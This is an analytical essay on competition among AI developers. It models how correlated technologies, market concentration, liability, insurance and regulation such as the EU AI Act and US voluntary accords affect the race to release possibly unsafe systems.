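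Internal records would be more useful than release dates. If they showed that a company moved a planned release earlier and canceled tests after a rival's announcement, competition would be the likely cause. Researchers could also study delays unrelated to safety, such as when a court order or a data-center fire keeps one developer out of the market for months. If its competitors then spent longer on testing, that would be good evidence that rivalry had been hurrying them.

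Testing the role of correlation would also require comparing competitors by how closely their technology resembles the delayed company's. Choi and colleagues' model implies that, with the first-mover advantage held equal, the most similar competitors would lose the most incentive to hurry. If all competitors slowed down equally, there would still be a race, but no sign that similar technology had caused it.

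## Is a diverse set of developers safer than a concentrated one?

Diversity can mean many companies or many technical approaches. Ten companies can all train transformers on the same web pages, and one company can develop two systems that have little in common. The number of companies mainly affects how hard they compete and who controls the technology, while the number of approaches affects how often their systems fail together.

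| | One approach | Several approaches |
|---|---|---|
| **One company** | A design flaw or a mistake by the company affects every user | A design flaw affects only some users, but one management decides when to release everything |
| **Many companies** | Users can leave a company that goes offline or bankrupt, but every company has the same design flaw | Users can escape both problems, but there are more chances for some system to fail |

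Language-model developers are closest to the case of many companies sharing one approach, though their models still perform differently in safety tests. A single company using several approaches is less familiar, but this happens in other industries. Airbus, for example, controls its A320 with two types of flight computer with different processors and separately written software, so that a bug in one type is less likely to disable both.

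### Five developers

The two-firm probabilities in Choi and colleagues' model extend easily to five firms. With probability ρ, a single draw makes all five technologies safe or all five unsafe. Otherwise, each firm gets its own draw. The chance that at least one is unsafe is then

ρλ + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − λ)⁵)

and the chance that all five are unsafe is ρλ + (1 − ρ)λ⁵. The table uses a prior risk of 0.1.

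| Unsafe technologies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 41% | 16% | 10% |
| At least two | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 8.2% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 8.0% | 10% |

If one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, independent technologies are much worse than similar ones. One might be enough if it helps someone build a biological weapon, since four safe competitors wouldn't undo the harm. If society can survive a failure as long as it has a safe system to fall back on, independent technologies are far better. They are already slightly better when a catastrophe requires two failures.

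Independence is less helpful when each technology is more likely to be unsafe than safe. If each of five technologies has a 60 percent prior risk of being unsafe, the probability that at least three are unsafe is 68 percent if they are independent and 60 percent if they are identical. Independence still makes it much less likely that all five are unsafe, at 8 percent instead of 60.

Real developers may form groups instead of being all alike or all different. Suppose three of the five use one approach and two use another, and each approach is unsafe with an independent probability of 0.1. The chance that nobody has a safe system is 1 percent, down from 10 percent with a single approach, while the chance that somebody has an unsafe one rises from 10 to 19 percent. Most of the benefit of a fallback comes from the second approach, since a third would cut the chance of having no safe system by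 only another 0.9 percentage points and raise the chance of at least one unsafe approach to 27 percent.

The second approach also has to be reasonably safe. Researchers who all study one design can share their discoveries, but work on a new design starts without that knowledge. If the second approach has a prior risk of 0.3, the chance that both approaches are unsafe is still only 3 percent, but the chance that at least one is unsafe rises to 37 percent.

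These figures leave out the order in which failures happen. When developers' technologies are similar, a failure that people survive is a strong warning about the others. If the prior risk is 10 percent and ρ is 0.8, one firm's failure raises another's risk to 82 percent, whereas with independent technologies it stays at 10 percent. France's nuclear reactors, which have a few standard designs and one operator, EDF, show both the benefit and the drawback of similarity. In late 2021, EDF found corrosion cracks in emergency cooling pipes at one reactor, so it knew to check similar ones. By the following spring, it had about a dozen reactors offline for inspection or repair.

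### What a second release teaches

Diversity also affects how much companies learn by releasing their systems. Choi and colleagues prove that two early releases give the firms at least as much joint profit as one, and strictly more unless the technologies are perfectly correlated or testing is perfect. The same holds for social welfare.

In the model, a second early release does not increase the expected damage in the first period, because the two firms split the same customers and each does half the damage if its technology is unsafe. The benefit comes in the second period, when a firm that waited would have only its imperfect test and its rival's experience to judge whether its own technology is safe.

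The table shows how much a second early release adds to joint profit, in units of one period's profit from a safe technology. The prior risk is 0.58, k is 0.8, and L and δ are 1.

| ρ | Test catches 75% of unsafe technologies | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.051 |
| 0.75 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the technologies become more alike, the value of a second release rises at first and then falls. At low correlation, a firm that waits trusts its own clean test and enters even if its rival has failed. As correlation rises, this is more often a mistake that an early release would have revealed. Once correlation is high enough that the firm stays out after its rival fails, a second release helps mainly when only one technology is safe, which becomes rarer as the correlation ρ approaches 1.

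A second release is less attractive if a catastrophe does the same damage however few customers the company has. When the risks are independent, a second release raises the chance of a catastrophe in the first period from 58 to 82 percent. This adds no expected harm in the model, because each catastrophe is half as large. If each were full size, the harm from the additional catastrophes could easily outweigh the value of the knowledge gained. Diversity is most useful for learning when companies can experiment on a small scale and withdraw what fails.

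### The monoculture argument

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose everything to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that relying on one algorithm can be harmful even without such a shock. In their model, employers choose between a shared algorithm and their own independent, less accurate evaluations.

Suppose two employers want to hire the same outstanding applicant, who accepts the first offer. The employers choose in random order. The algorithm identifies the applicant as outstanding 80 percent of the time, and each employer's own interviewer does so 60 percent of the time. The interviewers err independently of each other and of the algorithm. If both employers use the algorithm, they get the same answer.

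| | Each employer's chance of hiring the applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |
| One uses it, the other interviews | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with the interviewer | 92% |
| Both interview | 42% | 84% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they are less likely to hire the applicant than if both had relied on their less accurate interviewers, because an applicant the algorithm overlooks is missed by both employers.

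The loss in such markets may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies how much welfare a hiring market loses when employers follow their own interests instead of the best joint plan. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, and leaves other models as an open question. In the example above, the employers' choices reduce the chance of a good hire from a possible 92 percent to 80 percent. That loss is real, but missing a good applicant is a much smaller problem than an unsafe system that every hospital uses.

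The worry about AI users is closer to the farmers' problem. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Choi and colleagues cite, lists market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. A single point of failure is a component whose failure can disrupt a whole system. If most banks and hospitals use one model, a vulnerability in it could expose all of them to the same attack.

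Having more suppliers can reduce the risk of a widespread failure, even if they all use the same approach. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Organizations that used a competitor's software avoided the crash, even if the two products were similar. But a second AI developer doesn't protect users against an attack that works on both developers' models, so users also need developers whose models have different weaknesses.

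### Diversity needs new data

Developers can't necessarily make their models fail independently by dividing up the data they already have. Retraining on the same data doesn't fill its gaps, and Cohen and colleagues prove that reducing the chance of a joint failure can require more data, however developers use what they have.

Suppose one training example in a thousand concerns a rare emergency, and a model handles that emergency correctly only if it was trained on at least one such example. Five developers have 4,600 training examples between them.

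| | At least one model is unprepared | All five are unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| All five train on the same 4,600 examples | 1% | 1% |
| Each trains on a separate fifth | 92% | 1% |
| Each has 4,600 examples of its own | 5% | Almost never |

Dividing the data among the five developers does not make it less likely that all of them will be unprepared, since that happens only if the whole collection contains no example of the emergency. But it does make it almost certain that at least one will be. To get a reliable fallback, the developers need separate collections that are each large enough. Such collections are difficult to build when the developers have already collected much of the public web, although they could still gather different data from experiments, specialists or their own users.

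### Do more firms spend less on safety?

The monoculture argument is a reason to want more approaches, and perhaps more suppliers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, gives a reason to prefer fewer firms. In their model of speed and safety, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in a disaster that the paper calls doom.

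A simpler example than their model shows why. Several firms have equal resources, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. If the winner spent x percent of its resources on speed, the chance of doom is 30 + x percent. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and doom is worth -1 to every firm.

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance of doom | Expected value of AGI to the winner |
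|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 44% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 22% | 52% | −0.03 |

A firm with one equal rival has a 50 percent chance of winning, so it can gain at most 50 percentage points by going faster. With nine equal rivals, it starts at 10 percent and can gain up to 90 points. Each firm therefore devotes a larger share of its resources to speed when it has more rivals.

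The critical market size in this example is five. With more than five firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms continue to race. If one of ten firms dropped out, the other nine would still expose it to doom, and it would lose its chance of the prize, so its expected payoff would fall from −0.47 to −0.52. Dziuda explains the full model this way in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. The same reasoning could explain why executives warn about AI while investing heavily in it.

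Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because the firms spend some of them on safety. In their model, consolidation is therefore most promising if it brings the industry below the critical size and leaves each remaining firm better funded. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The simple example can't show how extra resources reduce risk, because its risk depends only on the share spent on speed, not on the amount spent on safety.

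Factors other than the number of firms can also lead them to race at a loss. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), the decision to race depends on how much of the cost of ruin a firm bears itself. Waiting becomes worthwhile again only above a critical level of private liability.

### How much would consolidation help?

In Gan's model, too, more laboratories make a race more dangerous, although here each laboratory has its own computing power, so a new one adds to the total instead of taking a share of it. The table shows the results for different numbers of laboratories, including one. By Gan's formulas, a single laboratory would choose the same pace as several under a common rule.

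| Laboratories | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

With more rivals, each laboratory has more potential winners to overtake and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. Most of the reduction in risk therefore requires a monopoly, which is the hardest kind of consolidation to defend on other grounds.

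These figures assume that, at a given pace, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest for the prize affects research most when there are three laboratories, and a laboratory may slow down when more join. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each additional laboratory up to five, because more systems could fail.

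Having many companies doesn't always lead to a race, though. If every company in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. This is an extreme case of many companies sharing one approach. Even a short delay before publication brings back part of the race, and ordinary imitation involves long delays.

The effect of competition on safety also depends on which companies are competing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that buy access to a language model and have to pay for safety problems it causes. These businesses prefer a safer model, so its provider can charge them more. The paper finds that competition among these businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. A merger between two developers could therefore have the opposite effect on safety from a merger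 between two of their customers.

### Would a monopoly be careful?

A monopoly can release too early even though it has no rival to beat. Suppose a catastrophe costs a firm one period's profit and society ten times that amount, and consumers gain as much from a safe technology as the firm does. Suppose also that testing catches 90 percent of unsafe technologies and that the model's two periods count equally. By Choi and colleagues' formulas, a monopoly releases without waiting for its test if the prior risk is below 53 percent, but waiting is better for society at any risk above 18 percent.

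Two competing firms with identical technology and a k of 0.8 would both release early at prior risks up to 59 percent, or 62 percent if each expected the other to do so. Replacing them with a monopoly would therefore remove only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap exists because a firm doesn't bear most of the harm, with or without competition.

A monopoly might be better than competing firms at developing different approaches. In the earlier case with perfect testing and a prior risk of 0.55, two technologies that both wait for their tests earn a total of 0.45 if they have the same design and about 0.70 if their risks are independent, because one is often safe when the other isn't. A company that owned both would receive the whole gain of 0.25, whereas a competing firm that switched to a different design would receive only half of it and its rival would get the rest.

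A company's incentive to develop a second approach can disappear once the first one works. If its existing product is profitable, it gains little from a new one that would mostly take its own customers. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. Society might still benefit from having the second approach in case a flaw later appears in the first, but the company would have to pay for a backup it hoped never to use. A newcomer has no existing sales to protect, so it may be more willing to develop the second approach.

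A monopoly might also have more money to speed up development. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a few large companies with high profits could gather the resources for more powerful models sooner than many smaller companies could. They could also use their buying power to get chips and researchers on better terms. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors hold total resources fixed when they compare different numbers of firms, so their comparison leaves out this effect.

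### Power and independent checks

Even a cautious monopoly would have a lot of power. If AI becomes important for research, government and defense, its only supplier could set prices, decide who gets access and influence the laws that apply to it. A government that depended on that supplier would struggle to shut down the supplier's system, even after discovering a serious flaw. An error of judgment by one group of executives would also affect everyone. The models in which consolidation is safer include the risk of catastrophe but leave out these dangers.

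Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of the September 2026 proposal to slow AI development warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. An established company has a financial reason to support limits on the number of developers, whether or not it believes the limits would improve safety. Its support is therefore weak evidence for limits, though the argument for them may still be right.

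Supporters of consolidation can reply that a few companies are easier to supervise. Inspectors have fewer laboratories to visit, and thieves have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. A small group can also slow down together more easily. If each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, a company with one rival can be 90 percent confident that nobody else will break it, while a company with nine rivals can be only 39 percent confident.

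However, consolidation in one country doesn't remove competitors elsewhere. Merging three American laboratories would end the race among them but not with Chinese developers. If the merged company expected to gain more by beating those developers, it could still choose speed.

With fewer companies, there are also fewer people with the skill and motive to find a developer's mistakes. A rival's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search in July 2026, and a sole developer would have had no rival to prompt one. Researchers who object to a monopoly's safety decisions can't join a competitor, and customers can't punish the company by switching.

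A rival that uses the same approach as a developer may overlook the same flaw. Goel and colleagues raise this problem for language models that evaluate other language models, because an evaluator is less likely to notice mistakes that it also makes.

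## Which policies would weaken the race?

Governments can also change what each company gains by releasing early, without changing the number of companies. They can make companies pay more for a catastrophe, reduce the advantage of being first, encourage companies to use different technology, or prohibit early release. Higher liability can align companies' joint interests with society's, but each company still has a reason to get ahead of its rivals. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the commitments that American developers made in 2026 are meant to make competing systems less alike.

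### When is a race bad for society?

A race to the bottom leaves the firms with less joint profit than if both had waited, but it may benefit consumers by giving them a safe product sooner. Choi and colleagues weigh the two effects using D, the total harm that a catastrophe does to society, and C, the benefit that consumers get from a safe technology in one period. Both are measured in units of one period's profit, so a safe technology is worth 1 + C to society. A firm's liability, L, is the part of D that it has to pay.

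In one example, two firms have identical technologies with a prior risk of 0.58 and a test that catches 90 percent of unsafe ones. If both firms release early, the expected harm is 0.58D. If both wait, a catastrophe happens only when at least one firm's test misses the flaw, so the expected harm falls to 0.11D. Early release also gives society an extra period of safe use with probability 0.42, which is worth 0.42(1 + C) on average. Early release is better for society only if D is below about 0.9(1 + C). If C is 1, the harm from a catastrophe would have to be less than about 1.8 times one period's profit.

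Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if D is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. Any race that reduces the firms' joint profit then reduces social welfare too, but a race can also reduce social welfare without reducing joint profit. In the example, early release maximizes joint profit if the test catches only 75 percent of unsafe technologies, but society would still prefer both firms to wait if D is 10 and C is 1.

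The result can fail when the second period matters much more than the first. Suppose the second period counts twice as much, the prior risk is 0.55, and the test catches only half of unsafe technologies. The expected harm is 0.55D if both firms release early and 0.83D if both wait, because waiting mostly postpones the catastrophe to a time when it does more damage. Releasing early would be the less harmful way to discover the flaw, as long as the firms could withdraw the system afterward.

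### Setting the right liability

With a perfect test, a single firm releases early if its expected profit in the first period, 1 − λ, is greater than its expected liability, λL. Society benefits from early release if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is greater than λD. Dividing both sides of the second condition by 1 + C makes it identical to the first when

L = D / (1 + C)

For a D of 10 and a C of 1, the right liability is 5. The firm pays half of the harm because it receives half of the benefit. If it had to pay all 10, it would release early only at risks below 9 percent, although early release would be better for society at risks up to about 17 percent. If it paid only 1, it would release early at risks up to 50 percent. The same formula works with imperfect tests and when two firms decide jointly, since it makes every social payoff 1 + C times the private one.

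However, a firm that releases early can also take customers from its rival. Taking customers doesn't change joint profit, so a liability that aligns joint profit with social welfare doesn't discourage it. Suppose the prior risk is 19 percent, the technologies are identical, testing is perfect, k is 0.8, L is 5 and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone then loses 0.14 on average in the first period but gains 0.243 in the second. Both firms therefore release early and earn 0.335 each, although each would earn 0.405 if both waited.

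Governments could set liability higher than the formula gives. The table shows what the two firms would then do at different levels of prior risk. Society would prefer early release when prior risk is below 16.7 percent and waiting when it is above that level.

| Liability (L) | Both release early | Two equilibria: both release early or both wait | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 20.6% | 20.6–24.2% | Above 24.2% |
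| 6.5 | Below 16.7% | 16.7–19.8% | Above 19.8% |
| 8 | Below 14.0% | 14.0–16.7% | Above 16.7% |

A liability of 6.5 stops the firms from racing when each would have released early whatever its rival did, but it still allows a FOMO-driven race. A liability of 8 prevents both kinds of race, but at risks between 14 and 16.7 percent the firms may both wait when society would prefer them to release. With a perfect test, that mistake delays release by one period, so setting liability slightly too high is probably safer than setting it too low. The exact figure is hard to choose because it depends on k and ρ, which nobody has measured well.

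How liability varies with market share also matters. The table assumes that a firm with half the market pays half the liability. If each firm instead owed the full amount for a catastrophe that its own system caused, then with L at 5 both would release early only at risks below about 13.8 percent. Between 13.8 and 20.6 percent, one would release early and the other would wait.

### When a developer can't pay

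A company can't pay more than it owns. If the right liability is 5 but a single firm with a perfect test has assets worth only 2, it will release early at risks up to 33 percent instead of 17. Raising its legal liability from 5 to 8 would have no effect, because the firm is what lawyers call judgment-proof.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether compulsory insurance could solve this problem. Suppose the firm with assets of 2 faces a 20 percent prior risk of catastrophe. Without insurance, its expected payment for a catastrophe is 0.4, less than its expected first-period profit of 0.8, so it releases early. An insurer covering the full liability of 5 would need to charge at least 1.0 for an early release, so the firm would do better to wait.

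Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. A firm that paid the same premium whether or not it finished its tests would have no reason to wait for them. Insurers can respond by inspecting the firm, adjusting its premium or refusing to cover it. Trout argues that this works best under a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. Under this proposal, a developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

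Accurate premiums would only correct L, so developers would still have a motive to take a rival's customers. But a single insurer could make all developers wait by refusing to cover each one until that developer had finished testing. The insurer would also need larger reserves if the developers it covered were likely to fail together, so it would have a reason to discourage similarity. It could do this by offering lower premiums to developers whose systems were unlike the others.

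In the United States, it is still unclear how liability law applies to AI. A federal task force set up in October 2026 is considering whether existing laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

### Open weights and public computing power

Choi and colleagues propose public support for open-weight models to reduce the first-mover advantage. If customers have a cheap alternative to the leader's product, the leader will keep fewer of them. But if many companies adapt the same open-weight model, their technologies also become more alike.

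Suppose the prior risk is 0.55, and an open-weight model lowers k from 0.8 to 0.7 but raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8. With perfect testing, the gain from a head start falls from 0.098 to 0.080. If k falls only to 0.75, the gain rises slightly, to 0.100. The policy is therefore more likely to help if the open-weight model takes customers from the leading developers than if it mainly replaces models that smaller companies would have trained. A published model also cannot be withdrawn, so a flaw discovered later could continue to cause harm.

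To encourage different approaches, Choi and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, for example through the National AI Research Resource in the United States. This could lower ρ if a developer adopted what the researchers invented. It would do little if they used the computing power to adapt the companies' existing models, as many academics already do. A funding program could avoid this by reserving part of its budget for projects with different designs or newly collected data.

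Even a very successful program to diversify technologies might not slow the race much. With perfect testing, the gain from a head start is proportional to 1 − λ + ρλ. Going from identical technologies (ρ = 1) to independent ones (ρ = 0) therefore reduces the gain by a fraction equal to λ, the prior risk. The gain falls by 55 percent when the prior risk is 55 percent, but by only 10 percent when the prior risk is 10 percent. Halving the first-mover advantage halves the gain at any level of risk. When systems are probably safe, the better reason to fund different approaches is to have a fallback if one fails.

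### Testing and incident reports

The effect of better tests on the race varies, because they can increase the joint value of waiting more than each firm's own incentive to wait. A government that pays for better tests may therefore also need to make firms wait for the results.

Incident reports let one company learn from another's failure, which also makes it more attractive to let a rival release first. One company could then release an unsafe system while the others wait. Sharing test results before release can avoid this, because no company has to release first for the others to learn.

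The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In November 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had received reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing.

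A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a duty to report might even discourage it from looking. Regulators could therefore also require developers to search their records for incidents, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July. The AI Office would then have to pass the useful details on to other developers, who can't learn from a report that stays confidential.

### Common safety standards

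Standards can make each system safer but also make developers more likely to fail together. Suppose a standard halves each firm's risk, from 20 to 10 percent, but leads both firms to use the same safeguards, which raises the correlation ρ from 0.3 to 0.9. The chance that at least one technology is unsafe falls from 31 to 11 percent, but the chance that both are unsafe rises slightly, from 8.8 to 9.1 percent. The standard is a great improvement if a single failure would be catastrophic, but it doesn't raise the chance of having a safe technology to fall back on.

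There is little direct evidence on how much standards would affect the similarity of AI systems. The effect should be smaller if a standard specifies a result, such as a limit on how often a model helps someone build a weapon, and lets each developer decide how to achieve it. Regulators would also need to vary the tests so that developers don't all neglect the same weakness.

Developers have mostly written their own rules so far. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Each framework describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Separate frameworks make it easier for companies to adopt different safeguards, but they also let each company decide how careful to be.

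### Making firms wait

A rule that made both firms wait would stop the race regardless of k, ρ, or what each firm expected its rival to do. Choi and colleagues think regulation based on risk assessment may be justified because governments have few ways to change k and ρ. Fear of missing out strengthens their argument, since it can cause a race even when the technologies are independent.

A regulator would need a rough idea of the risk. If D is 10, C is 1 and testing is perfect, delaying a technology with a 10 percent risk forgoes 1.8 in benefits on average and prevents only 1.0 in harm. At a 20 percent risk, delay forgoes 1.6 and prevents 2.0. If D is 100, delay is worthwhile at any risk above about 2 percent.

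Developers may know more about these risks than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), whom Choi and colleagues cite, found that a standard tax on harm can't produce the best outcome because the regulator can't observe what developers believe about their systems. They propose a two-stage policy, with one stage for experiments and one for public release.

A fairly small fine could stop a race if companies were certain to pay it. In the earlier example with perfect testing, perfect correlation and a prior risk of 0.55, releasing early is worth 0.035 more than waiting if the rival waits, and 0.085 more if the rival releases. A fine of 0.1 for releasing before the tests are finished would exceed both gains. The company would owe the fine as soon as it released early, so the regulator wouldn't have to collect it from a firm bankrupted by a catastrophe.

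A national rule can't stop a company from releasing its system elsewhere, and countries may be reluctant to slow their own companies. Choi and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding a global race may require cooperation between the United States and China. They compare this to how the United States and the Soviet Union managed the risks of nuclear weapons.

### Agreements between developers

Firms can sometimes enforce an agreement to slow down without a regulator. Fudenberg and Koh analyze an agreement in which both firms advance only as fast as safety allows, and both race forever if either breaks it. They prove that, if the hazard isn't too high, the threat of a permanent race sustains the agreement exactly when each firm values permanent restraint at least as much as permanent racing.

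Faster progress in safety research makes such an agreement easier to keep, because the firms give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows this with a constant hazard and the parameters of the earlier example. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, restraint is possible only if the hazard is at least 0.5. If safety advances at three quarters of that speed, a hazard of 0.25 is enough. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 0.5, so the firms still have to expect each other to slow down. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows as the technology gets further ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close the speed of safety progress comes to the maximum.

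Higher liability would also help weaken the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to maintain if firms considered some of society's losses as well as their own.

Competition authorities may be suspicious of these agreements, because rivals that delay products together might also be protecting their prices. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shield them from competition, according to Baker Botts. A narrow agreement to finish certain tests before release would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down.

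### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Virkkunen said that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them, and that developers must monitor their models after release. A 2026 amendment postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

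The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers could remove much of the reward for an early release in Europe. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before each release, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

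The AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had occurred in Europe. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

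### Voluntary commitments in the United States

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators could make tests more reliable. If they could also tell outsiders how quickly each company was advancing, each company would notice sooner if the other was racing. A company that was racing only because it feared being left behind might then be willing to wait. But the evaluators can't provide this reassurance about companies that haven't joined, or about any company if they aren't allowed to disclose what they see.

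Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the commitment as part of his proposal to slow the whole industry. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, as Crowell & Moring explain in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks. The accord has no formal means of enforcing these promises, and President Trump called them "morally binding".

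The companies and the administration added deadlines at a meeting on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

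In terms of Choi and colleagues' model, the accord could improve testing, but its published commitments don't require a company to delay a release until an auditor is satisfied. A separate presidential order from June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring. A company has a reason to skip this check if it expects its rivals to skip it.

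### Policies aimed at similarity

The AI Act, the evaluator commitments and the accord don't limit how similar developers' systems can be. The accord could make the systems more alike if the companies adopted the same minimum standards. If they also hired the same auditor, that auditor could miss the same flaw in each system. The AI Act's training summaries may help outsiders see which data sources developers share, but they can't show how often two models fail together.

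Regulators could measure how often different developers' models fail in the same situations by giving every model the same confidential safety tests. Governments buying AI systems could then use the results to choose a second supplier whose model fails in different situations from the first. This would give developers a financial reason to make their models different, and it would pay for a fallback that most individual customers have little reason to buy.
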